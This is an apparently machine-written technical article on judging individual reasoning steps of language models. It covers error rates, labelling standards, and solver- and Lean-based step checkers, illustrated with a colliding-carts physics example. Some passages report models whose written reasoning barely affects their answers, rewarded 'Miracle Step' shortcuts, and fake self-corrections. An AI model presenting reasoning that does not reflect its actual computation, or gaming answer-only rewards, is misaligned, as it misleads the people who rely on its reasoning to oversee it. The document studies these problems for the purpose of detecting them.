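# Detecting defective reasoning steps in language model output with a lightweight evaluator

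## Reasoning steps, evaluators and why the final answer is set aside

Step-level evaluation judges each step a language model writes on its way to an answer, whether or not the answer is right. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then draws one, usually a likely one. The probability of the drawn token is called the token probability, and whoever runs the model can store these probabilities with the text.

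Current models write out intermediate work before they answer a problem that is at all difficult. This work is the reasoning path, which research papers mostly call a "chain of thought" or a "trace". A step is a part of the path that makes a claim or an inference and that a reader can judge on its own. The generator is the model that writes the path, and the evaluator is a program or a second model that reads the steps and flags the defective ones. A lightweight evaluator uses few resources compared with the generator, whether measured in parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), running time or calls to a large model. An evaluator that used as much computation as the generator would double the computation needed for every answer.

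Judging a final answer requires an answer key, which seldom exists outside benchmarks because people mostly ask a model questions they can't already answer. An evaluator can, in principle, judge reasoning steps without a key, and doing so shows where the reasoning went wrong. But it requires a standard for what makes a step defective, and much of the disagreement in the figures below comes from different standards.

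### The two carts

A 2 kg cart moving at 3 m/s hits a resting 1 kg cart, and the two stick together. The task is to find the final speed and the energy lost. Suppose a generator writes this path:

| Step | Text | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | "Carts that stick conserve momentum; momentum is conserved; so they stick" | invalid inference |
| S2 | "Momentum is 6 kg m/s" | sound |
| S3 | "Kinetic energy is conserved in every collision" | false |
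| S4 | "Speed is 6/3 = 2 m/s" | sound |
| S5 | "Energy is 9 J before and 6 J after" | sound |
| S6 | "3 J is lost" | sound |

Both results are correct, so anyone grading only the answer would give full marks. But the logic in S1 is invalid. Its premises are true and the carts do stick together, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because carts that bounce apart also conserve momentum. S3 gets the physics wrong, because only elastic collisions keep kinetic energy constant, and this one turns a third of it into heat and deformation. These errors don't affect the results because no later step uses S1 or S3.

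An evaluator can use three kinds of signal. A logical-rule violation is a step that does not follow from its premises or that contradicts an earlier statement, as with S1. A domain-rule conflict is a step that contradicts something a field takes as fixed, such as a physical law or a dosage limit, as with S3. A probability anomaly is an unusual value or pattern in the token probabilities, such as a sudden drop while the generator was writing S3. It suggests that the step may be defective but does not identify the defect.

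All of this concerns written reasoning, which may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this by cutting a path off at successive tokens, forcing the model to answer at once, and comparing the probability of its eventual answer with the probability after the full path. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 tasks. On 18 of them, the average difference ended below 0.1, where 0 means that the cut changes nothing. A value near 0 means the model has in effect settled its answer before it writes any reasoning. A flag on S3 therefore establishes that the path contains a false sentence, but not that the generator relied on it. Nor does the absence of flags prove that the computation was sound.

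### Measures of an evaluator

Recall is the share of defective steps that the evaluator flags. Precision is the share of flagged steps that are defective. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound steps that the evaluator flags. If an evaluator flags S1 and S5 in the carts path, its recall is 1/2 (it misses S3), its precision is 1/2 (one of the two flagged steps is defective), and its false-alarm rate is 1/4 (it flags one of the four sound steps).

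Many evaluators score each step and let the user choose the threshold above which a step is flagged. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the quality of these scores without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random defective step scores higher than a random sound one, and guessing gives 0.5. Suppose the defective steps S1 and S3 score 0.9 and 0.4, and the sound steps S2, S4, S5 and S6 score 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3. Pairing each defective step with each sound one gives eight pairs. The defective step scores higher in every pair except S3 and S5, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875.

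Precision also depends on how common defects are. For an evaluator with a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, two in three flags are correct if one step in five is defective, but only about one in seven is correct if one step in fifty is defective.

### How often right answers contain wrong steps

Published estimates of how often right answers come with faulty reasoning range from almost never to more than half. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,000 solutions to problems from a mathematics training set. The solutions came from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with its long "thinking" mode switched off. A second language model judged each step. Of the 1,928 steps in solutions with a right answer, 350 (18.2%) were wrong. In solutions with a wrong answer, 49.9% of the steps were right.

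Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, report nearly the opposite for mathematics. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare solutions to MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, with reference solutions, and found that the rate of mismatches between answer and process was "extremely low across all models". Mismatches were common on a different task, in which a model reads two responses to the same prompt, writes a critique of them and names the better one. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right response with a flawed critique in 26.1% of cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 33.6%, and a 7-billion-parameter judge model in 44.2%.

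Wang and colleagues attribute the contrast in their own results to the number of possible answers. A preference question has only two, so a model can choose the right one by luck, while a wrong derivation rarely produces the right number. This is plausible, but it cannot explain why Xie and colleagues found so many wrong steps in mathematics. Three other differences probably explain that finding.

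One difference is that the 18.2% is a share of steps. Counted by solution, exactly half of the right-answer solutions in the same data (194 of 388) had at least one wrong step. The problems also differ in difficulty. Qwen3-8B solves 86.8% of MATH-500 but got only about 39% of the sampled training problems right, and a model working near the limit of its ability has more chances to make a mistake and recover from it.

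The judges also differed in strictness. Xie and colleagues' judge assessed every step and was instructed to mark a step incorrect if it contained any error. A judge that compares a whole solution with a reference can overlook an inconsequential error. Both judges had access to the right answer, which may make an evaluator more likely to accept the steps behind it. The standard for preference judging was stricter in another way, because a critique that was true but missed a response's main flaw counted as unsound. The two studies differ in all these respects at once, so their figures cannot show how much each difference contributes to the gap.

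*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) is the clearest example of how much the standard alone can change a figure. It covers 10,734 reasoning paths from three older models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and counts a right answer as flawed when its reasoning scores below 0.8 on the paper's own scale. By that rule, 50% to 69% of right answers were flawed, and even on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the range was 44% to 63%. A lower cut-off would have given lower figures for the same text.

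Deterministic checks don't depend on a judge's discretion, but they miss many errors. *EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on engineering problems generated from 150 templates that compute every intermediate quantity. One of its checks recomputes each calculation shown in a response. Among responses with correct answers, it flagged at least one calculation in 0.6% of those from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 23.2% of those from Qwen3-235B. The other nine models fell in between. A domain expert confirmed 171 of 189 flags, so most are real errors. Part of the spread reflects how much work each model shows, since Qwen3-235B displayed about ten checkable calculations per response and DeepSeek about three.

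These rates are lower bounds, because the arithmetic check and a language-model judge together found only 36% of the flawed steps inside right answers on a separate set of expert-labelled responses. Gull and colleagues inserted 60 misstated rules, errors of the same kind as S3, into the reasoning behind correct answers. No deterministic check caught any of them, and four language-model judges labelled at most about a third as errors. For harder material, Gull and colleagues cite earlier work in competition mathematics, where as many as half of right answers rest on erroneous steps.

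The best human-labelled evidence outside mathematics and engineering comes from *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026). Ten models answered questions from supplied documents or exam passages, and trained annotators marked each of 2,044 steps in 437 paths as supported by the source or not. Of the paths with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. This figure is not directly comparable with those from the other studies, because it is a share of flawed paths and theirs are shares of right answers. The test set also leans towards hard cases, because Pham and colleagues chose paths on which three model judges had disagreed. Still, the final answer is close to useless as a detector on such material, since it would miss about half of the flawed paths.

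### What training on answers alone does to the steps

Most reasoning models go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several paths for a problem, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the successful paths more probable. Usually, every token of a path gets the same credit, so training a generator on the carts path would reinforce S3 as much as S4.

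This need not make reasoning worse, and Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, give an argument that on average it makes reasoning better. Let a sound path reach the right answer with probability $\alpha$ and an unsound one with probability $\beta$, and let $p$ be the share of sound paths. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average reward is $\mu = p\alpha + (1-p)\beta$. The training method credits each path by its distance from that average. For sound and unsound paths the expected distances are

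$$\alpha - \mu = (1-p)(\alpha-\beta), \qquad \beta - \mu = -p(\alpha-\beta),$$

each divided by the spread of rewards. As long as $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$, sound paths gain and unsound ones lose.

The outcome then depends on the gap between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which can shrink in several ordinary ways. If a question has only two possible answers, $\beta$ is high from the start. An error that no later step uses, like S3, hardly lowers the chance of a right answer, so training does little to remove it. A model may also recall the answer. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied a 4-billion-parameter model after outcome-only training and sorted its unsound right-answer solutions into six types. One type, the "Miracle Step", is a jump to the correct expression without a derivation. When they made the model answer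 without any reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most likely candidates for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps, against 63% for the other types. They suspect memorisation from earlier training but describe the link as correlational.

Larger models also produce unsound solutions. Mang and colleagues picked 32 questions on which every right answer from their small model had been unsound, and judged 4 of 29 GPT-5 solutions and 12 of 25 o4-mini solutions to be unsound. Those are rates on questions chosen to provoke the fault. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) warns of the opposite problem: if the starting model is weak, correct intermediate steps may lead to a correct answer too rarely for training to favour them.

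The measurements support a modest version of the optimistic argument. Wen and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after outcome-only training, and counted a success only when an automated judge accepted both the answer and the reasoning. The trained model did better on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competition problems at every number of attempts up to 1,024. It showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems. In their own training run, the share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose slowly from the first training steps. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of those responses still contained flawed reasoning.

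Yu and colleagues instead tested, on 40 tasks, whether the answer depends on the written reasoning and whether another model can recover the answer from that reasoning alone. During training, dependence fell in 19 tasks and recoverability fell in 17. Both improved reliably only in tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. Where both measures ended low, a model trained to answer directly did about as well, so the reasoning had contributed little. Yu and colleagues used mostly puzzles and a 3-billion-parameter model, a very different setting from the competition mathematics of Wen and colleagues. The two results are compatible, because training on answers can raise the share of sound derivations in tasks that require one and leave the text vague in tasks that don't.

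Changing the training helps. Yu and colleagues raised both measures without losing accuracy, either by first fine-tuning on a few dozen worked explanations or by adding either measure to the reward. Mang and colleagues based rewards on problem-specific checklists and cut Miracle Steps from 175 to 50. But errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which they attributed to longer derivations with more room for small mistakes.

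## Deciding which steps count as defective

Developers of an evaluator must decide what counts as a defective step before choosing a detector. They must decide where each step begins and ends, what standard it has to meet, how to label the steps after an error, and how to handle statements the generator later retracts.

### Cutting the path into steps

Most evaluators split the output into steps at marks in the text. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives splitting by sentence and splitting at double line breaks as the simple rules. *PDCR* (2026) describes two methods that need more from the generator. One trains it to write markers such as "Step 1:", and the other splits the text where the generator's confidence in the next token changes.

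Generators differ in where they put line breaks, so line breaks don't reliably mark reasoning steps. For *PROCESSBENCH*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had human experts find the earliest wrong step in 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems. Some generators broke the text so often that many steps were logically incomplete, while others packed several inferences into one paragraph. Zheng and colleagues therefore removed every line break and had a 72-billion-parameter model insert new ones. The model altered the content in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and they dropped any solution whose final answer had changed. This works for a benchmark, but a model of that size is too large for a lightweight monitor.

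Steps that are too short lose their context. If a program cuts S1 into its three clauses, the last one reads "so they stick", which nobody can judge on its own. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) reports that trained evaluators penalise valid partial steps for this reason, and that the field has no principled way to decide where a thought begins and ends. Errors are harder to locate when steps are too long. If S1 to S3 form one paragraph, a single flag covers two defects and a sound calculation.

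The cut also changes the share of steps that are defective. In the carts path, two of the six steps are defective (33%). Splitting S1 into three steps makes it two of eight (25%), and grouping the original six steps into two paragraphs of three, each counted as one step, makes it one of two (50%).

Treating each sentence as a step has its own drawbacks. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), by Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, did this when testing models on altered versions of familiar logic puzzles, and about 17% to 19% of the sentences only restated a clue or an earlier finding. These sentences are easy to judge correct, so counting them makes both the defect rate and the false-alarm rate look lower. The number of sentences also varied by model. When the answer was wrong, a Qwen model wrote 51 on average and a Llama model wrote 5, so an average over all steps would mostly describe the Qwen model.

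A step is best defined as one claim or inference, together with the premises it uses. If only a text rule is practical, splitting by sentence is a reasonable start, provided that the program joins fragments such as "so they stick" to the text before them.

### The standard a step has to meet

Lee and Hockenmaier sort the standards in use into four criteria:

- Groundedness: the step agrees with the facts in the question and in any supplied documents.
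- Validity: the step contains no error. Some researchers take this to mean that it follows from earlier steps (or at least doesn't contradict them), others that its calculation or conclusion is correct.
- Coherence: earlier steps have supplied what the step needs. "We add 42 to 16" is incoherent if nothing explains where 42 came from.
- Utility: the step helps to reach the right answer.

The definition of a defective step must exclude utility if the evaluator is to ignore the answer. Researchers often measure utility as the chance of reaching the known correct answer from a given step, which requires an answer key that a monitor doesn't have. Utility would also miss the defect in S3 of the carts example, because S3 doesn't stop the generator from reaching 2 m/s and 3 J and so scores no worse than a harmless remark. A correct calculation would score low if it were part of an approach that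 leads nowhere.

Lee and Hockenmaier collected results in which evaluators trained on utility labels were significantly worse at finding invalid steps than evaluators trained from the same base model on validity labels. Training on both kinds of label gave a strong evaluator, so utility labels may still help in training even though utility can't define a defect.

Coherence is partly subjective. One research group marked the statement "A part of something is present in that something" as a necessary step in a science explanation, and another marked it as unnecessary. Zheng and colleagues use a narrower rule that is easier to apply. They count a missing condition or justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution.

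That leaves groundedness and validity, and neither quite covers S3. Kinetic energy doesn't appear in the question, so S3 doesn't conflict with the given facts, and no earlier step contradicts it. S3 is false because it contradicts physics, so the standard of validity has to include the rules of the field.

*NeuReasoner* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes such rules in its instructions to GPT-5 for finding errors in reasoning paths. Besides miscalculations, the instructions list "domain violations": dividing by zero, taking the logarithm of a negative number, and applying a theorem outside its valid conditions. S3 is a domain violation because it applies a rule for elastic collisions to all collisions. The instructions also cover conclusions that don't follow from the previous step, invented values, and dropped cases, as when a step assumes without proof that $x$ is positive.

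Two of their instructions need changing before reuse. They told the judge to ignore inefficient or circular reasoning, because a separate check looks for loops. That makes sense for repetition, but it could also lead the judge to pass an argument that assumes its own conclusion, which is a logical defect. They also told the judge to consider only whether a statement is factually or mathematically false. A judge that took this literally would pass S1, because the carts do stick.

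### Wrong premises and wrong inferences

In S1, the premises and the conclusion are true, and only the inference between them fails. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues split each step into a premise and a conclusion and judged both. They call a correct premise with an incorrect conclusion a "deductive failure", and an incorrect premise with an incorrect conclusion a "compounded failure". They call an incorrect premise that happens to produce a correct conclusion "fortuitous correctness", and found it in less than 6% of steps.

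S1 falls between these categories. Their guidelines require a valid derivation for a sound step and an incorrect conclusion for a deductive failure, and S1 has neither. Their automated judge applied a better test by checking whether the conclusion follows when the premise is assumed to be true, and S1 fails it. But a false conclusion that follows validly from a false premise passes this test, so the judge could classify such a step as fortuitous correctness.

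It is cleaner to record separately whether a step's premises are true and whether its inference is valid. Checking a premise requires the question, the supplied documents or a rule of the field, while checking an inference requires only the premises. The distinction is just as useful outside mathematics. In law, for example, misreading a clause is a different mistake from reading it correctly and misapplying it. *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (2025) divides premise errors into misinterpretations, invented facts and irrelevant premises. It classifies conclusions separately, with a category for correct conclusions from false premises.

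### The first error or every error

The simplest scheme marks only the earliest error, as ProcessBench does. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a step that computes $x = 2$ when the correct value is 3. Later steps may apply algebra correctly to the wrong value, and it is debatable whether those steps are errors.

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, turn this into a rule about prefixes. A prefix is the question plus the first $t$ steps. Let $y_t = 1$ if it contains an error and $y_t = 0$ if not. Adding a step can't remove an error from what comes before it, so

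$$y_{t+1} \ge y_t .$$

If the reasoning does not backtrack, a prefix stays defective once it contains an error, and the first error is at the smallest $t$ with $y_t = 1$. Jia and colleagues accordingly labelled the first wrong step and every step after it as incorrect to train a comparison model on individual steps.

In the carts path, $y_t$ is 1 from S1 onwards. These values are correct for the prefixes, but as step labels they are wrong for four of the six steps. They also don't show that S3 is an error, because $y_t$ is already 1 by then. Jia and colleagues justify the convention by saying that later steps inherit the error, yet no later step here uses S1 or S3. In ProcessBench, many of the first errors come early in the solution, so first-error labels leave much of the text unlabeled.

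Separating inherited errors from new ones requires a record of which earlier steps each step uses. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) had a language model find each step's premises, the smallest set of earlier steps sufficient to verify it. A model then checked the step's logic against those premises alone. They call a mistake in the step itself a "native error", and a valid step with a wrong premise an "accumulation error".

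In the carts path, S4 uses S2, S5 uses S4, and S6 uses S5. If S2 had given the momentum as 5 kg m/s, the speed would have been 5/3 m/s and the final energy about 4.2 J. S2 would then have a native error, and S4, S5, and S6 would each have an accumulation error.

Checking steps this way raised the accuracy of error identification by 6 to 16 percentage points. However, finding the premises is extra work, and small models are unreliable at it. Across four mathematics datasets, Qwen 2.5 7B found 60% to 73% of the premises, compared with 89% to 95% for the 32-billion-parameter version. Llama 3.1 8B found 80% to 89%, but on the hardest dataset about half the premises it listed were wrong. Missing a premise is the most harmful error because it can make a sound step look unsupported.

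First-error labels suit a monitor that stops the generator at the first alarm. A monitor that reviews finished paths needs labels for every native error, with inherited errors labeled separately so that one error in S2 doesn't count as four.

### Guesses, abandoned attempts and corrections

Models trained for long reasoning often hesitate, try an approach, drop it and return to an earlier point. Lee and Hockenmaier note that existing metrics handle this badly. A step such as "Wait, this reasoning is not correct" contradicts the previous text and contributes little to the answer, so it scores low on validity and utility even when it is right.

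*Beyond the First Error* (2025) proposes two labelling rules for such paths. Under "error propagation", a step that builds on an earlier error without correcting it counts as incorrect. Under "error cessation", a step that corrects the error, or starts a new approach without errors, counts as correct. Steps after an error can therefore be correct, which the prefix convention rules out.

The word "wait" is weak evidence that a model has corrected an error. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) found that only 30% to 40% of the reflections written by an earlier generation of reasoning models were valid. *FoE* (2026) distinguishes true corrections from refusals, where the model denies the error or keeps it, and from fake corrections. In the solutions Qwen3-8B wrote after its first, refusals and fake corrections replaced true corrections as the dominant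 behaviour. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that training on reflection-rich examples raised accuracy by improving the first attempt, not by teaching models to fix mistakes. An annotator should therefore find the claim that replaces the error and check it before treating the error as corrected.

Jia and colleagues suggest representing the path as a graph of the claims still in force. A retraction deletes claims from the graph, and the evaluator scores what remains. If the predicted chance of an error falls after a step, the step counts as an improvement. They offer this as a conceptual extension and report no experiments on it.

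Human annotators can get much the same result by separately recording whether a step is defective and whether the generator has withdrawn it by the end. Suppose the generator had followed S3 with "Wait, these carts stick, so kinetic energy is not conserved". S3 would still be defective, but withdrawn, and the new step would be sound. In the actual path, S5 contradicts S3 without withdrawing it, so annotators would record S3 as defective and not withdrawn.

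A step that introduces a guess should not be labeled defective just because the guess is false. "Suppose the final speed is 3 m/s" does not assert that the speed is 3 m/s, and a proof by contradiction deliberately starts from a false supposition. If a later step treats the guess as established, that later step should be labeled defective.

### A labelling guide for the carts

For each step, an annotator can work through these questions in order:

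1. Does the step claim or infer anything? If it only restates or supposes something, leave it out of the count.
2. Which premises does it use, and are they true according to the question and the rules of the field?
3. If the premises were true, would the conclusion follow?
4. If a premise is wrong, did the error come from an earlier step? If so, mark this step as inherited.
5. Does the step still stand at the end of the path?

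All six steps of the carts path still stand at the end, and none has an inherited error.

| Step | Uses | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | A true rule about momentum | Defective: invalid inference | Carts that bounce apart also conserve momentum. The question says that these carts stick, but that doesn't repair the argument. |
| S2 | The question | Sound | 2 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 6 |
| S3 | Nothing earlier | Defective: domain rule | Only elastic collisions conserve kinetic energy. |
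| S4 | S2 and the question | Sound | The joined carts have a mass of 3 kg. The question, not S1, establishes that they stick. |
| S5 | S4 and the question | Sound | ½ × 2 × 3² = 9 and ½ × 3 × 2² = 6. It contradicts S3, but S3 is the false statement. |
| S6 | S5 | Sound | 9 − 6 = 3 |

An automatic check is most likely to mislabel S5. A program that looks only for contradictions with earlier statements would pass S3 and flag S5.

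Careful annotators also disagree. Zheng and colleagues recruited people with doctoral-level mathematical expertise, tested them, and gave them reference solutions because the annotators hesitated without them. Three annotators judged each solution, and if they disagreed, up to two more joined until three agreed. About 30% of the solutions were still discarded, mostly because too few annotators agreed. Among the remaining solutions, the first three annotators agreed on the location of the error in 66.7% of the flawed grade-school solutions and 47.8% of the flawed solutions in the hardest, olympiad-level set. For error-free solutions, the figures were 95.9% and 80.1%. These figures exclude the discarded solutions, so agreement across all the solutions must have been lower.

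Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report much higher agreement, 89% to 93% for each pair of their three annotators. These figures are not corrected for chance, and the guidelines told annotators to mark an error when in doubt, which decides some borderline cases for them. Agreement also depends on whether it is measured over steps or whole solutions. If two people agree on 90% of individual steps, and their disagreements are independent, they agree on every step of an eight-step solution 43% of the time.

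## Checking steps against the rules of logic

S1 in the carts path is a logical error, and a program can find such errors without using any physics. It needs the step and its premises in a formal language with exact grammar and meanings. Most checkers use first-order logic, which has names for objects, predicates for their properties and relations, the words "and", "or", "not" and "if", and the quantifiers "for all" and "there is". A language model usually translates the text into this notation. The translation then goes to a solver, a program that decides whether a set of formal statements can all be true together.

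### Two queries and three verdicts

The procedure has four parts:

1. Translate the question and every step into formal statements, with the same symbol for the same thing throughout.
2. For each step $s$, record the premises $P$ that it cites, which may be parts of the question, earlier steps or general rules.
3. Ask the solver whether $P$ and $s$ can both be true. If they can't, $P$ contradicts $s$.
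4. Ask the solver whether $P$ and the negation of $s$ can both be true. If they can't, $s$ follows from $P$, because no situation makes the premises true and the step false.

| $P$ together with $s$ | $P$ together with not-$s$ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | Possible | Contradicted |
| Possible | Impossible | Entailed |
| Possible | Possible | Undetermined |
| Impossible | Impossible | None: $P$ contradicts itself |

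A step is undetermined when the premises neither prove nor disprove it, so it may still be true. Confusing "undetermined" with "false" can severely distort a measurement. *Conflict-Aware Fusion* (2025) compared the labels of a logic benchmark with results from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. On a sample of 187 questions, Lean's results matched 99.0% of the "true" labels but only 36.6% of the "false" ones. The benchmark labels a statement false whenever the premises don't establish it, whereas a false result in Lean requires a proof of the negation.

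A solver can also run out of time, since no program can settle every question in first-order logic. A monitor should record a timeout separately, because it is not evidence for or against the step.

### The carts in formal notation

S1 uses two premises and draws one conclusion:

$$\text{stick} \rightarrow \text{conserved}, \qquad \text{conserved} \qquad \therefore\ \text{stick}$$

All three statements are true if the carts stick together, so the premises don't contradict the conclusion. But if the carts bounce apart, both premises are still true and the conclusion is false, so the premises don't entail it either. The verdict is therefore "undetermined", which is a defect in a step presented as an inference. Logic textbooks call this mistake affirming the consequent.

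The verdict changes if $P$ contains the whole question. The question states that the carts stick, so "stick" becomes a premise and S1 passes. Both of the solver's verdicts are correct, because the first check tests the generator's argument and the second tests whether any available premise supports the conclusion.

The question alone doesn't determine whether S3 is true. If the checker nevertheless keeps S3 as a premise and reads the steps in order, it will flag S5, which is sound but contradicts S3. If S5 had come first, the checker would have flagged S3 instead. The solver's output doesn't show which of the two steps is false. Only a rule from outside the reasoning path, in this case one from physics, can settle that.

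Keeping S3 does more damage if the checker tests entailment first. Let $P$ contain S3, the masses, the speeds before and after, and the formula $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$. Together these imply that 9 equals 6, so no situation makes all of $P$ true, and therefore none makes $P$ true and a later step false. The checker would mark S5 and S6 as entailed, and would do the same for any other claim, such as "300 J is lost". A checker therefore has to test whether $P$ is consistent, then whether it contradicts the step, and only then whether it entails the step.

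### Which premises to allow

The two results for S1 are worth keeping together, as *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) does for derivations written by people. It first checks each step against the support cited for it. If that fails, it checks the claim against all the original premises. It treats a failed check as a failure to verify the step rather than as proof of an error. S1 would fail the first check and pass the second, as expected for a true conclusion with a bad argument.

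This works only if the recorded premises are the ones the step actually uses. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) uses GPT-5 to list the earlier steps that a step directly relies on, but its prompt adds that the listed premises should make the step fully verifiable. A model that took this literally would add "the carts stick" from the question, and S1 would then pass the check. Mukherjee and colleagues' definition carries the same risk because it also requires the premises to be sufficient. To catch S1, the prompt has to request the premises that the text cites, even if they are too weak to support the step.

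In *LogicGraph*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) check each step against only the premises it cites. They built 900 puzzles by working backwards from a conclusion through seven basic argument forms, then had a language model turn the formulas into stories about topics such as grant funding and clinical trials. They asked the tested models for as many separate proofs as they could give. The evaluator works without a reference proof. A language model splits the answer into proofs, replaces phrases such as "from the previous step" with explicit references, and translates each step for Prover9, a theorem prover for first-order logic. Prover9 then tests whether the cited premises entail the step, and whether the premises used in the whole proof are enough for its conclusion.

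With DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as the translator, this evaluator matched the human annotations on 98.80% of steps and 95.22% of whole proofs. The same model, used as a judge and given a reference solution, matched them on 77.25% of steps. The best of the three language-model judges reached 87.19%.

Part of the difference comes from judges filling gaps. In one proof, a step concluded that something was "controlled" because it was operational and had dispensers, without citing the rule that connects these facts. Prover9 rejected the step, but the language-model judges accepted it, possibly because the rule appeared elsewhere in the puzzle. A judge that fills gaps this way would probably pass S1 too. The DeepSeek judge also made the opposite mistake, rejecting a valid step that Prover9 proved. That step handled two cases at once (one of two things holds, each rules out infection, so there is no infection).

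The agreement figures come from favourable conditions. Four co-authors did the annotation. The stories began as formulas, so each sentence has a clean formal reading, and the translator saw examples that paired formulas with sentences. Overall agreement also doesn't measure recall or the false-alarm rate. People writing about tax law or medicine, by contrast, leave most of their premises unstated, so a strict checker rejects nearly everything.

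### Supplying what the text leaves out

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, let a language model supply the unstated premises. Their system keeps a growing set of accepted formulas and processes the steps in order:

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet translates the step. If the existing vocabulary lacks a term, the model declares a new symbol and tries again, up to three times. After that the system marks the step "untranslatable".
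2. The solver Z3 tests whether the accepted formulas contradict the step. If they do, the system records a contradiction and leaves the step out of the set.
3. Z3 tests whether the accepted formulas entail the step.
4. If neither holds, the model proposes supporting premises from the question, a supplied document or common sense. The system discards any that conflict with the set. If the rest still don't entail the step, it records the step as "ungrounded".

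A path passes only if every step does.

| Dataset | Material | Paths that pass | Right answers among passing paths | Right answers among all paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | Small sets of facts and rules | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ | Biomedical questions | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| SARA | Tax law | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

Without the generated premises, only 3.3%, 2.9% and 0.6% of the paths passed, so most of the coverage comes from premises that a language model wrote.

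The fourth column, which Feng and colleagues call "precision", counts correct final answers. Passing paths end correctly more often, by a wide margin on ProofWriter and a narrow one on BioASQ, but the column doesn't measure how many flagged steps were defective. The same figures imply that about 44% of the correct-answer paths on ProofWriter failed, and more than 80% of those on SARA. Some of these paths must contain real defects, while others contain sound steps that the system could not support, and nobody can count each kind without step labels.

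One of the paper's examples shows how easily the three verdicts can be confused. Charlie was born in 2005, and a step claims that he is at most 18 in 2023. The model supplies the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year, and the step then follows. If the step had claimed "at most 15", the paper's formulas would leave it undetermined, because a ten-year-old Charlie satisfies both bounds. Feng and colleagues mistakenly say the system would report a contradiction. That would require a second premise, that a person's age is at least the current year minus the birth year minus one, which people supply without noticing but a solver can't.

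In another example, a puzzle states that the mouse eats the tiger and that the rabbit eats the dog. One step claims that the mouse eating the tiger is the only case of one animal eating another. The puzzle contradicts this claim, but the system recorded it as ungrounded because the extracted premises omitted the sentence about the rabbit and the dog. Translating the whole question at the start would have produced the right verdict.

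In the carts path, this design would let S1 through, since the model can take "the carts stick" from the question. S3 is a bigger concern because the model might generate the same false rule as a commonsense premise, and S3 would then be entailed. An optional language-model judge reviews the generated premises to prevent this. It rated 84% to 93% of the commonsense premises acceptable, so a fair number were bad, and the judge also makes mistakes.

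### Proofs in Lean

A proof assistant can express more mathematics than most solvers can handle, but a person or model must supply the proof. In *Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o writes a theorem for each step whose truth would justify that step. If the step transforms an inequality, for instance, the theorem has the old inequality as its premise and the new one as its conclusion. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, then makes up to 16 attempts at a proof, and the proof assistant Lean checks each attempt.

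A step ends in one of four states: no check needed, translation failed, proved, or not proved. The system never tries to prove a step's negation, so none of these states means "contradicted". An unproved step may be false, or it may be true but too hard for the prover or badly translated.

Liu and colleagues ran the system on 43,652 steps from Llama 3.1 solutions to 500 competition problems. It produced valid Lean statements for 30,809 steps, or 70.6% (the paper reports 72.2%), and proved 25,017 of those, or 57% of all steps. Of the proved steps, 56.7% came from solutions with the right final answer, compared with 40.4% of the steps whose proof failed. This is a weak signal, but the comparison uses final answers, and a sound step can come from a solution that goes wrong later.

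They therefore don't flag a step just because its proof failed. Instead, a tiny network reads the sequence of states and predicts whether the final answer is right. In picking the best of five Llama 3.1 solutions to MATH-500 problems, this network alone reached 55.1% accuracy, a process reward model (a model trained to score steps) reached 58.1%, and the two together reached 60.0%. The states themselves are the useful part for a step monitor, because the network predicts only whether the final answer is right.

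*LeanSide* (2026) has better labels. Experts reviewed 137 proofs that people had written in natural language with the help of a Lean-based system, and marked 1,038 steps correct and 117 wrong. Of the 56 fully correct proofs, the system marked 11 as containing an error and 4 as incomplete, so about a quarter of them didn't pass. The proofs average about eight steps, and if false alarms were independent, a rate of roughly 2.5% per step would be enough to flag one in five correct proofs.

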